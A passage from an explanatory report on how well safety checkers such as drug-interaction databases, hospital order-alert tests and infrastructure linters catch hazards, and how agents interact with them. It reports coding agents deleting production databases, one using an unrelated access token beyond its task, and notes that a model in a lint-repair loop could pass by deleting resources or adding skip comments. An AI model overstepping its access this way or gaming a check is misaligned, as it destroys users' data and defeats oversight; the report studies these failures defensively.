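Co and colleagues attribute the difference to how each hospital implemented and configured the software. The vendor of a hospital's record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. All the hospital characteristics they recorded, including vendor, size, ownership and location, together explained 3.7%. This doesn't prove that configuration explains the rest, because the researchers did not examine the hospitals' settings, and some of the variation in a short test is due to chance.

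Results from 2024 make their explanation more convincing. In one chain of 17 hospitals, all with the same record system and knowledge base, scores ranged from 69% to 93%. In another chain of 16, they ranged from 26% to 89%.

Two of the study's five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and benefits from the conclusion that the product works and the installation is at fault. The study covers only 2017 to 2019 and leaves out two categories that the company could not test without a hospital system. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) covers both categories at 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. The hospitals averaged 52.4% on drugs that conflict with a laboratory result and 32.6% on reminders to monitor a drug's effects.

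The most serious limitation is that Co and colleagues did not measure false alarms. A checker with every alert switched on also warns about many acceptable orders, and doctors may stop reading its warnings. The 94% shows what the knowledge base contains, but a hospital might not be able to work with every alert on.

Higher scores seem to go with fewer injuries. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study by Leung and colleagues, in which the rate of preventable drug injuries was 43% lower for every 5% increase in score. If that relationship held from 66% to 94%, it would eliminate about 96% of preventable injuries, which is hard to believe. Hospitals that maintain their alerts carefully are probably careful in other ways too, so the alerts may explain only part of the difference.

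### A 90% pass rate

Hospitals' average score on the test rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, according to Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, while the number of hospitals taking it grew from 157 to 1,812. Scores reached 85.6% for simple checks, such as those for allergies and interactions, but only 46.1% for checks that need more information about the patient. Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75%.

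The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports a much higher figure, but it is the share of hospitals that met the standard, which rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. To meet the standard, according to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must enter at least 85% of its inpatient medication orders by computer and get alerts for at least 60% of the test's prescribing errors. A hospital whose software misses 40% of these errors can therefore pass. The average score and the pass rate are especially easy to confuse for 2018, when both were about 66%.

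Hospitals choose whether to take part. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues expect the volunteers to be more interested in safety than other hospitals, so the true national average is probably lower.

### Do drug databases agree?

Leapfrog's experts based their answer key on real incidents. Many other tests, including most of the drug-interaction tests of language models described earlier, use a single drug database as the answer key. These databases list very different interactions, so it matters which one a test uses.

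*Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (Hecker, Frahm and colleagues, 2022) checked the medicines of 627 German patients against three databases. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared entire databases: the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines agency's Thesaurus, and Micromedex, a commercial product widely used in the US. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. Every prescription included a drug that prevents clotting, though many of the interactions were between the patient's other drugs.

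| Comparison | Databases | Pairs in at least one | Pairs in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 318 (18.9%) |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, all drugs | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 6,970 (5.7%) |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, shared drugs only | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 44,719 | 6,970 (15.6%) |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 107 (9.4%) |

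Some of this disagreement is harmless. The BNF and Thesaurus cover only drugs licensed in their own countries, so the overlap rises from 5.7% to 15.6% when the comparison includes only drugs that all three databases cover. MediQ also distinguishes pairs with no known interaction from pairs its editors have not assessed, but Hecker and colleagues counted both as "no interaction".

Other gaps are harder to justify. Niacin, a vitamin that doctors also use to lower cholesterol, can cause serious muscle damage when combined with statins. The BNF graded this combination as severe and Micromedex graded it as major, but Thesaurus did not list it. The antifungal voriconazole raises the amount of tadalafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, in the body, but Micromedex did not list this interaction.

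The BNF and Micromedex agree somewhat better about the most serious interactions. Micromedex lists only 28% of all the BNF's pairs at any grade, but 48% of the pairs rated severe in the BNF are in Micromedex's top two grades. For Thesaurus, the corresponding figures are 28% and 19%, so a severe grade in the BNF is a poor guide to how the French agency will grade the same pair.

The choice of database therefore has a large effect on a gate that blocks only severe interactions. In the multiple sclerosis study, Stockley's graded 264 of its 706 pairs as severe, and MediQ only 10 of its 1,161. Of the 336 pairs graded severe in at least one database, only six were graded severe in all three. Shareef and colleagues give the example of the anticoagulant apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac, which Micromedex rates as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. A gate set to block major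 interactions would stop this order using Micromedex's rating but allow it using either of the others.

### What disagreement means for an answer key

Comparing databases shows how uncertain their recall is, but not which one is right. If all 1,684 pairs in the multiple sclerosis study are real interactions, Stockley's includes 42% of them and MediQ 69%. If only the 318 shared pairs are real, both databases include all of them, but 55% of the pairs in Stockley's and 73% of those in MediQ are false alarms. This range does not account for real interactions missing from all three databases.

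A database can also look unreliable when it is graded against another database. If a tester used the pairs from Shareef and colleagues to grade Drugs.com against Lexicomp, Drugs.com would have a recall of 29%, because it lists 170 of Lexicomp's 582 pairs. Its precision would be 28%, because only those 170 of its own 598 pairs would count as correct. Micromedex would have a recall of 40% and a precision of 57% on the same test.

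In the Turkish intensive-care study, UpToDate listed an interaction, at any grade, for 52% of the combinations that GPT-5 warned about. Drugs.com scores lower than that when checked against Lexicomp. The two comparisons used different patients and counting methods, so they don't show that GPT-5 is the better checker. But another database might have supported many of the GPT-5 alerts that UpToDate did not.

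Experts also disagree about what deserves an alert. Leapfrog cites common anti-inflammatory painkillers taken with thiazide diuretics as an "inconsequential" combination that should not interrupt the prescriber. According to Kontsioti and colleagues, the BNF grades the same combination as severe and Micromedex grades it as major, because of the risk of acute kidney failure. A checker that follows either database would lose credit on that part of Leapfrog's test.

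Hecker and colleagues recommend consulting more than one database, which is sensible for a person reviewing one patient. An automatic checker that warned whenever any of its databases flagged an interaction would catch more interactions but also raise more false alarms. Kontsioti and colleagues suspect that commercial databases already list too many interactions, because omitting one could expose the company to legal claims.

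### Linters on planted faults

Testing a linter is easier because a researcher can put a known fault into a file. Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*. Kubernetes runs software across many servers according to configuration files. The researchers assembled 79 security recommendations, 67 from published guidelines and 12 from their own experience, and wrote 241 files that each violated one recommendation but were otherwise secure. Some recommendations were tested with several files, and a scanner got credit for a recommendation if it found the fault in any of them.

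The table gives results for ten scanners with their default settings. The precision column is calculated from the paper's F1 scores. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so P = F1 × R/(2R − F1).

| Scanner | Built-in rules | Faults found, of 79 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 43 | 54.4% | about 100% |
| Trivy | 169 | 42 | 53.2% | about 100% |
| Polaris | 44 | 41 | 51.9% | 68% |
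| Kubescape | 262 | 34 | 43.0% | 55% |
| Checkov | 113 | 30 | 38.0% | about 100% |
| Terrascan | 35 | 25 | 31.6% | about 100% |
| KubeLinter | 63 | 24 | 30.4% | about 100% |
| Snyk | 45 | 22 | 27.8% | 85% |
| kube-score | 39 | 20 | 25.3% | 59% |
| Kubesec | 22 | 19 | 24.1% | about 100% |

The best scanner found just over half of the faults, although most of the faults came from published guidelines. The number of rules a scanner had was a poor predictor of how many faults it found. Polaris found more faults with 44 rules than Kubescape did with 262.

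Precision would probably not be as high on ordinary files. Each test file was secure apart from the planted fault, so a scanner had little else to flag. A real file has many settings that break some recommendation for a good reason.

All ten scanners were weak on permissions, which matter a great deal for an agent that can grant itself or others access. KICS did best, with 12 of the 26 faults of this kind, and Checkov found 5. (The paper's text says that no scanner exceeded 40% in this category, but 12 of 26 is 46%.)

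Combining scanners catches more faults. Nine of the ten give severity ratings, and together they rated 61 of the 79 faults, so running all nine would have caught at least 77%. But 17 faults had a rating from only one scanner, and the ratings often conflicted. When a file left a container's main file system writable, Kubesec rated the fault informational and kube-score rated it critical. As with drug-interaction checkers, a gate that blocks only critical findings would behave very differently depending on which scanner it used.

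Results for one kind of file may not carry over to another. Trivy found more Kubernetes faults than Checkov, but Checkov was stricter on Terraform files that Vargas and colleagues generated with language models. When the prompt named the required checks, every file that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, which the researchers had set to ignore minor findings. Checkov's strictness does not mean its results are correct. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of Terraform repairs by language models, treats Checkov's rules as one version of a security policy, with gaps that a test relying on Checkov alone would share.

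### Linters on real defects

Linters find far fewer of the mistakes that developers actually make. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) covers 719 confirmed defects from 185 open-source projects, 533 of which led to a crash, an outage or incorrect operation. The researchers sorted the defects into 15 categories and ran eight tools, including Checkov, KubeLinter and Kubesec, on the projects' files. Seven categories had no rule in any tool. The paper reports an average recall of about 1% or lower for each tool. Its results by category imply a slightly higher figure, about 3% for Checkov in the categories that at least one tool could detect.

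Only 92 of the 719 defects concerned security, so the figures partly measure how well the tools find faults they were not designed to find. The most common category was a reference to something that did not exist or had the wrong name. But Checkov also did badly on security, finding about 2% of the 76 real defects in access permissions, compared with 19% of the planted permission faults.

One reason is that the real defects included accounts with too few permissions as well as too many. A linter can flag an account that has access to everything, because that is nearly always unwise. But it would need information about what the application does to detect that an account lacks access to a data store it needs.

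The researchers also counted an alert as correct only if it matched the category, file, location and pattern of a defect in their collection. Alerts about problems missing from the collection counted as false, so the measured precision, which averaged 28% at best, is probably lower than the tools' true precision.

Some of the gaps are easy to fill once someone has studied the defects. The researchers wrote a linter, ConShifu, for two of the seven unsupported categories: fixed values where a template should supply them, and leftover resources that nothing uses. They reported 44 of its findings to the projects' developers, who had confirmed 26 as valid by January 2025. The researchers concluded that a checker for five of the other categories would need data from the running system, which scanning the files cannot provide.

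### Testing the installed checker

It is safest for an agent to treat a checker's recall as unknown until someone has tested the checker where it is used. In Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?*, Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, similarly warns hospitals never to assume that their medication safety systems work as intended. Co and colleagues want hospitals to run tests like Leapfrog's at least once a year on AI applications that order medicines.

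The clinic could adapt Leapfrog's method by having its agent place dangerous orders for invented patients. The agent should place them through the same tools it uses for real patients. If the hospital's software shows alerts only on a doctor's screen, an agent that orders through another interface won't receive them, however well the hospital scores. The tester should also record whether the gate held the order back or only issued a warning.

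The invented patients need realistic records, with brand names, old diagnoses and missing laboratory results, because tidy records would hide matching errors. The test also needs harmless orders, because a checker that refuses every order has perfect recall. Results by category are more useful than the average, because a hospital with typical scores could rely on its allergy alerts but would need another safeguard against drugs unsuitable for older patients.

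A laboratory could test a chemical chart the same way. It would take mixtures from accident reports, enter the names on the containers' labels and count the correct warnings. Even a complete chart needs this test, because it fails if a substance is in the wrong group.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of recall. If a checker catches 20 of 30 dangerous orders, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Even if it catches all 30, it could be missing nearly one dangerous order in ten. The clinic would need to test about 300 dangerous orders with no misses to be 95% confident that its checker misses at most 1% of similar orders.

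## Where do checkers fail on new or unlisted cases?

When DrugBank's online checker has no entry for a pair of drugs, it returns "No interactions found" and cautions that the two may still interact, according to *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients*. A pharmacist can take the caution into account, but an agent can't if its software passes on only the result. The agent may then treat a missing entry as evidence that the combination is safe.

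Researchers can make the same mistake. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 658 outpatients with chronic diseases at two Vietnamese hospitals. They checked the herbs and drugs of the 320 patients who took herbal medicines against four databases, and report that 100 of the 320 (31.3%) had at least one potential interaction. However, 135 of the 320 took a plant that none of the databases included, and the paper describes these patients as impossible to evaluate. If the 100 all came from the other 185 patients, the rate among those 185 is 54%. The 31.3% figure treats patients the databases could not assess as having no interactions.

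### A verdict for cases nobody has assessed

A checker can avoid this error by returning one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | The knowledge base lists the danger | Stops, or asks someone who may override |
| Known safe | Someone assessed the action and found no significant danger | Goes ahead |
| Not covered | Neither of the above | Finds out more, takes a precaution or asks a specialist |

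Suppose the clinic's patient on warfarin drinks tea made from vối leaves, the plant most often missing from the four databases in the Vietnamese study. A checker with two verdicts finds no problem with the tea, so the agent does nothing. With the third verdict, the checker reports the tea's effect as unknown, and the agent could ask a pharmacist or request an extra clotting test, which would protect the patient whether or not the tea affects warfarin. An agent that manages servers could similarly take a backup before an unfamiliar operation.

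In the invented clinic from the first section, the checker left 810 orders unflagged, of which 43 (5.3%) were hazardous. Suppose 110 of the 810 involve a product missing from the knowledge base, and these include 25 of the 43 hazardous orders. With an added "not covered" verdict, the checker can separate those 110 orders, of which 23% are hazardous, from the other 700, of which 2.6% are. The agent then knows where extra care is most useful.

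Those 700 orders still contain 18 hazards, because "known safe" is a hard verdict to justify. Many databases mainly record interactions, so a missing entry for two familiar drugs may mean that the editors reviewed the pair and found nothing, or that they never looked at it. MediQ records the difference, but a developer can easily lose it when combining databases. Phan and colleagues' severity scale puts Micromedex's "Unknown" on the same level as Stockley's "Nothing expected", although only Stockley's label is a judgement about the pair. A checker built on that scale could not return the third verdict.

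If a developer treats every missing entry as "not covered", the agent will need help with many ordinary prescriptions. A workable compromise is probably to let pairs of long-established drugs through and keep "not covered" for products that are new, rare or missing from the database altogether.

Even in that narrower sense, the third verdict can be common. Ungureanu, Popa and colleagues (2024), in *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs*, looked up 144 psychiatric drugs with each of 10 prostate cancer drugs in three databases:

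| Result | Lookups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction listed | 816 | 18.9% |
| No interaction listed | 2,434 | 56.3% |
| Psychiatric drug missing from the database | 1,070 | 24.8% |
| Total | 4,320 | 100% |

A checker that could only answer "interaction" or "no interaction" would report no interaction 3,504 times, and in 31% of those cases it would have had no data to look up. The paper gives the number of psychiatric drugs missing from Drugs.com as both 34 and 43, but only 43 fits the total when added to the 24 missing from Lexicomp and the 40 missing from Medscape. The paper's list includes old drugs and ones that few countries use, so most patients would encounter fewer gaps.

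### Missing items and missing entries

An item missing from the database is the easiest gap to detect because the lookup fails, but this only happens if the checker is given the item. In the Vietnamese study, 307 of the 320 herb users (96%) had not told their doctors or other health workers about the herbs, so a checker reading their records would not have found the herbs there. More than a third of these patients said nobody had asked. An agent that takes a patient's history could at least ask about herbs every time.

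A checker has more trouble when both drugs are in the database and only their interaction is missing. Jeong, Su and colleagues looked for such cases in *Discovering Severe Adverse Reactions From Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interactions Through Literature Analysis* (2024). According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study uses AI to cast light on harmful drug-drug interactions* (2024), the team used software to search 160,321 articles from 1962 to 2023 for severe reactions to pairs of drugs. They found 111 candidate interactions and tested them against the medical records of more than 3.4 million patients.

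DrugBank holds more than 1.3 million interactions but had never listed nine severe ones that journals had already reported and the records supported. For example, methadone taken with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin may dangerously slow breathing, and the cancer drug ibrutinib taken with the heart drug amiodarone may raise the risk of an irregular heartbeat. The painkiller tramadol may cause hallucinations when taken with the antifungal fluconazole.

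DrugBank probably lacked more than nine interactions, because the team considered only drugs that at least one of five liver enzymes processes, and only interactions that a journal had reported. DrugBank may also have listed many of the other candidates, so nine in 111 isn't a miss rate.

The confirmation is also limited because people who need both drugs may be sicker to begin with. Patients who took both were over 90% more likely to have the side effect than patients who took one. Another of the nine is kidney damage in patients who take clarithromycin, an antibiotic, with the antifungal voriconazole. Someone who needs both may have a serious infection, which can itself harm the kidneys.

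### When the evidence is thin

Other hazards are in a database on the strength of very little evidence. Phan and colleagues found 120 different pairs of a herb with a drug, or of two herbs, that at least one of the four databases flagged:

| Databases that flagged the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 104 |
| Two | 11 |
| Three | 3 |
| All four | 2 |

The databases overlap much less here than on common drugs. The exact split is uncertain, because the paper's pair counts for the four databases add up to exactly 120, which would leave no overlap at all. The paper's agreement calculation also leaves out pairs that none of the four databases flagged, even though the databases agree on those pairs, so the paper goes too far in describing the agreement as worse than random classification would produce.

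According to Phan and colleagues, knowledge of herb interactions is based largely on isolated case reports and poorly documented observations. Products also vary, so a ginseng entry that is correct for the preparation in a case report may be wrong for the one a patient bought at a market.

A checker that treats any entry as a known hazard would interrupt the agent for weak reasons. Green tea accounted for 75 of the 307 flags in the study (a pair counts again for each patient and each database), and the databases rated only 12 flags as major. Requiring two databases to agree would remove most of these interruptions, but it would discard the first reports of real dangers. It's better to return the strength of the evidence along with the severity, so that the agent can tell a severe hazard based on one case from a severe hazard that is well established.

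### Three items at once, and conditions outside the table

A table that lists drugs in pairs has no row for three drugs taken together. A list of n drugs contains n × (n − 1) × (n − 2)/6 triples, so the clinic patient's eight drugs make 56 and 15 drugs make 455. Nobody could test every triple, and most tests would add nothing to what the pairs already show.

Some three-drug combinations do matter. *Efficacy and safety of combining low-dose methadone with ongoing opioid treatment* reports on two cancer patients whose QTc interval became too long. This interval measures how long the heart takes to recharge between beats, and a value above 500 milliseconds can lead to a fatal rhythm. The interval reached 507 in a man taking methadone, the antibiotic levofloxacin and the antidepressant trazodone. It fell to 420 after his doctors stopped the levofloxacin and reduced the trazodone. The interval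 reached 532 in a woman taking methadone, levofloxacin and fluconazole. She could not stop the levofloxacin or the fluconazole, so her doctors lowered the methadone from 20 to 15 mg a day, and her interval fell to 425.

A pair table might well have flagged methadone with levofloxacin, since both can lengthen the QT interval, but it would not have estimated the combined effect of three drugs. The two cases don't prove that all three were needed to produce the effect, because the man's doctors changed two drugs at once.

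Whether a listed pair is dangerous can also depend on conditions such as dose. *Methadone in Cancer-Related Neuropathic Pain* describes a treatment programme in which taking methadone with benzodiazepines carried a higher risk of overdose when the methadone dose was above 120 mg a day. It also cites a large study of patients on prescription opioids, in which those who took at least 900 mg of gabapentin a day had almost 60% higher odds of an opioid-related death. If a database entry contains only the two drug names, the checker gives the same answer at every dose. The tool call contains the dose of the new drug, so the checker could use these thresholds if the database stored them.

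The order of events is harder to check because the tool call doesn't contain it, and a drug-interaction table has one row for each pair of drugs, whichever the patient started first. *Association of initiating CYP2D6-metabolized opioids with risks of adverse outcomes* describes earlier research in which patients already taking certain opioids had higher risks, such as worsening pain, if they then started an antidepressant that blocks the enzyme CYP2D6. Researchers knew much less about patients who start the opioid after the antidepressant, although this order is more common.

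The same two chemicals can be more dangerous to mix in one order than the other. Chemists dilute concentrated sulphuric acid by adding it slowly to water, because water poured into the acid can boil and spray it out of the container. Temperature can matter just as much, since a mixture that reacts gently in an ice bath may run out of control when warm. To account for mixing order or temperature, a checker would need the written procedure or a reading from the equipment.

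### Why class rules reach further than lists

Storing rules about classes instead of individual pairs, as NOAA's chart does for chemicals, closes some of these gaps. *The Role of Clinical Pharmacogenetics and Opioid Interactions in Pain Management* explains that the antidepressants fluoxetine, paroxetine and bupropion all inhibit CYP2D6, the enzyme that turns tramadol into its most active form. A patient who takes one of them with tramadol may get less pain relief and have more unconverted tramadol in the blood.

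A list needs a separate entry for tramadol with each antidepressant, while one class rule covers tramadol with any drug that inhibits CYP2D6. Once someone records that a new drug inhibits CYP2D6, the rule applies to it immediately, before any doctor has reported a case. If 20 drugs inhibit the enzyme and 30 depend on it, a list needs 600 entries, while a class system needs 50 classifications and one rule. Adding another inhibitor takes 30 more list entries but only one more classification.

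Class rules can also handle some three-drug combinations. If the database marks each drug that lengthens the QTc interval, a rule can count how many of them a patient takes and warn when the count reaches two or three. The rule needs one fact per drug and no table of three-drug combinations.

When a rule covers a class of drugs, the class has to match the mechanism of the interaction. A rule that all antibiotics strengthen warfarin would be wrong for rifampin. A rule that covered every drug affecting a given enzyme would miss differences in strength and direction, which *Opioid metabolism and drug-drug interaction in cancer* shows for methadone. The cancer drug enzalutamide strongly speeds up an enzyme that breaks methadone down, so the pain may return, and patients should not take the two together. Imatinib, dasatinib and nilotinib slow the same enzyme weakly or moderately, so methadone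 may build up, and the interaction is rated as potentially significant.

Enzyme rules could probably have flagged the nine interactions that DrugBank lacked, because Jeong and colleagues looked for pairs in which one drug may slow the breakdown of the other. But a crude enzyme rule would also flag many harmless pairs. Vanderbilt University Medical Center estimates that the five enzymes in the study process about 80% of all drugs, so the chance that two randomly chosen drugs are both in that group is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Fewer pairs would share the same enzyme, and fewer still would affect each other enough to cause harm.

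The prostate cancer study gives an idea of this drawback in a real database. Drugs.com listed an interaction in 416 of the 1,010 lookups it could perform (41%), compared with 205 of 1,200 for Lexicomp (17%) and 195 of 1,040 for Medscape (19%). Part of the difference came from darolutamide and bicalutamide, two prostate cancer drugs for which Lexicomp and Medscape listed hardly any interactions. Drugs.com listed interactions for them much as it did for the other drugs in their class, several of which can disturb the heart's rhythm.

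According to Ungureanu and colleagues, researchers have not clearly established whether these two drugs also affect heart rhythm, though the whole class may do so because of lower testosterone. If the effect does extend to the whole class, Drugs.com was right to include the two drugs before there was direct evidence; otherwise, the additional heart-rhythm warnings are false alarms. Any new drug added to a class rule may likewise get a correct early warning or a false alarm, and the rule can't cover a drug that nobody has classified.

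### How long do linters take to cover a new cloud service?

Cloud providers keep adding services, and a linter has no rules for a service until somebody writes them. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, is one example. AWS (2026) gives its launch date as November 2023. Release notes from Rapid7 (2024), NewReleases' *github bridgecrewio/checkov 3.2.213*, Turbot's *aws-bedrock v5.3.0* (2025) and Trend Micro (2026) show when four security tools added something for it:

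| Tool | What it added | Date | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 InsightCloudSec | Bedrock agents as a type of resource | June 2024 | 7 |
| Checkov | A rule that agents use a customer-managed encryption key | About August 2024 | 9 |
| Turbot | A control for agents' encryption | September 2025 | 22 |
| Trend Micro Template Scanner | Support for agents in Terraform files | March 2026 | 28 |

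AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, less than five months after Trend Micro's scanner began to support it. The table covers only one service, and the four additions are not equivalent, so it doesn't show a typical delay. A Terraform scanner can't cover a service until Terraform supports it, which may account for some of the delay.

A checker's first rule for a service also falls far short of full coverage. Checkov's rule checks only the encryption key, so an agent with permission to delete every database in the account could still pass.

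Rules for newly disclosed software flaws arrive faster. According to *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026), if a rule only has to match a version number, security companies generate it automatically and ship it within hours or days. If the danger also depends on the configuration, such as whether a server is reachable from the internet, an engineer has to read the notice and write a query, which typically takes several business days. These times are Pathak's description of industry practice, not measurements.

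Pathak proposes that each customer's system should derive its own rules whenever a new flaw appears in a public catalogue or a new server appears in the customer's account. Customers would then not have to wait for an engineer or the next release. But Pathak excludes dangers that no catalogue describes, such as breaches of a company's own policies, and those dangers are often the ones that matter when an agent makes a mistake.

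### An agent deletes a production database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. The founder's account is in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and it used the token to send this request to the hosting company, Railway:

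`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume held the production data, and Railway's system deleted the backups along with it. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy, while rental firms had customers whose bookings they could no longer see. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and Tom's Hardware report that Railway later recovered the data.

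No rule that covered the call could block it. The agent's instructions prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover the deletion, which was a request to a hosting company and not a command to git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Another instruction, never to guess, did apply, but both instructions were text in a prompt, which the model could ignore. Crane also points to the guardrails against destroying production systems that Cursor advertises in its documentation, but any that were active did not stop the call.

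Narrower permissions would have stopped the call even if nobody had foreseen it, because a token limited to the staging environment would not have worked on a production volume. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited in this way. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that they can, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave access to far more than its job required.

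Railway already had a suitable safeguard, but only in its web dashboard, where it waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person had deleted. Deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that the grace period applies only to the dashboard and quotes the documentation's warning that the deletion is permanent. The danger was therefore documented, but nobody had turned the warning into a check.

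An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes similar behaviour in Railway's own code. A function that normally schedules a deletion for later deletes immediately if certain information, such as the user's identity, is missing. The post does not connect this function with the PocketOS deletion, but it shows how missing information can lead to the most dangerous outcome, whereas a cautious design would delay by default.

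After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. This class rule is useful because it applies to every volume, so it works without identifying which ones hold production data. A checker with only the text of the request could not have determined whether the volume held production data, because the volume's identifier does not reveal its environment.

In another incident, the danger came from a file that the agent had swapped. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live systems behind a course website in February 2026 while using Claude Code. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata), Grigorev says he had moved to a new computer without Terraform's state file, which records what Terraform has built. Terraform therefore started to create everything again, and he asked the agent to delete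 the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one.

The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Because the agent used the old file, the command removed the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The file from an hour earlier would have limited the deletion to duplicates. AWS restored the database a day later from a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account.

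A linter would have found nothing dangerous in the configuration files, because the danger came from running an ordinary command with the wrong state file. A list of risky commands that included `terraform destroy` could have made the agent ask for approval. But Grigorev saw that the agent planned to use the command, and he thought it made sense, so he would probably have approved it. Deletion protection on the database, which he switched on afterwards, would have blocked the deletion regardless of what anyone believed about the state file.

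Newer models make this kind of mistake too. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Can models reason their way to unlisted hazards?

A model might flag a dangerous drug pair that no database lists, based on how the drugs work. Tests that use a database as the answer key can't measure this ability, because they count a correct warning about an unlisted pair as a mistake. It is therefore unclear whether any of GPT-5's many warnings about unlisted pairs in the Turkish intensive-care study were correct.

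The Vanderbilt work also leaves the question open, because its software found interactions that someone had already published and then looked for them in patient records. The nine interactions would be a poor test for a current model, which may have been trained on the same articles. A fair test would use interactions that researchers confirmed after the model's training data ended. It would mix them with similar drug pairs that showed no added harm in patient records, so that indiscriminate warnings would lower the score.

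False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. *Discovering clinical drug-drug interactions with known pharmacokinetics mechanisms* (2024) notes that pharmacokinetic mechanisms are well documented but remain hard to connect to serious harm in patients. A model may correctly predict that one drug will raise the level of another but cannot reliably predict whether the rise will hurt anyone, a weakness it shares with broad class rules.

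The deletion incidents offer a little evidence about models outside medicine. Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The advice was sound, and Claude gave it without a rule for the situation. Yet the same agent later replaced the state file and ran the command that destroyed both sets of infrastructure.

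After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. That was the right check to make, but the agent wrote this after the damage was known, so its answer is poor evidence that it could have identified the danger beforehand.

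## What happens when an agent revises its action until the check passes?

When a gate rejects an action, it usually returns the reason, and the agent tries again. This block-and-revise loop can turn a dangerous action into a safe one. It can also produce an action that is just as dangerous but that the checker no longer recognises. The best evidence comes from infrastructure code, because developers routinely run a model and a linter in a loop:

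1. The model writes a Terraform file.
2. A linter such as Checkov scans the file.
3. The surrounding software sends any errors back to the model.
4. The model writes a new version, and the linter scans it again.

The loop ends when the file passes or the model runs out of attempts.

In an early test, Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) had GPT-4o write 165 templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, and gave it the linter's errors ten times (*Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*). The number of errors fell quickly at first but levelled off after about five rounds, partly because some fixes created several new errors. They also noted that an empty file always satisfies the linter's schema, so passing doesn't prove that a file does what the user wanted.

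### How much the loop helps

Newer models make better use of the errors. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) gave three models 50 faulty Terraform files, each with one target warning to fix. A repair counted as verified if the new file was valid, the target warning was gone, and there were no new rule failures. In the loop, the software returned the results of these tests to the model and allowed up to two retries.

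| Model | One attempt, general request | One attempt, with details of the rule | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

One file left a server's disk unencrypted. Sonnet first switched off the server's public internet address, which looks like a security improvement but doesn't encrypt the disk. The scan still reported the missing encryption, and Sonnet added it on the second attempt.

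Most of the benefit came from the first retry. Opus fixed 17 files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and one on its third. Feedback occasionally made things worse. In the loop, Sonnet failed to fix three files that it had fixed after a general request, but it fixed 15 others that the general request had left unfixed. On 20 Kubernetes files, both Claude models succeeded every time without a loop.

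The loop had three attempts and the other methods had one, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the feedback. More seriously, Checkov both supplied the feedback and judged the result, so a model could pass by deleting the unencrypted disk or by adding a comment that makes Checkov skip the rule. Chauhan recorded how much of the file each repair changed, but did not count a large change as a failure.

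### Repairs that undo earlier work

A model can fix one setting and break another that was already correct. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) looked for this in 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large, both from 2024, wrote a Terraform file and then repaired it up to five times. The study tracked 30 Checkov checks from one version of the file to the next.

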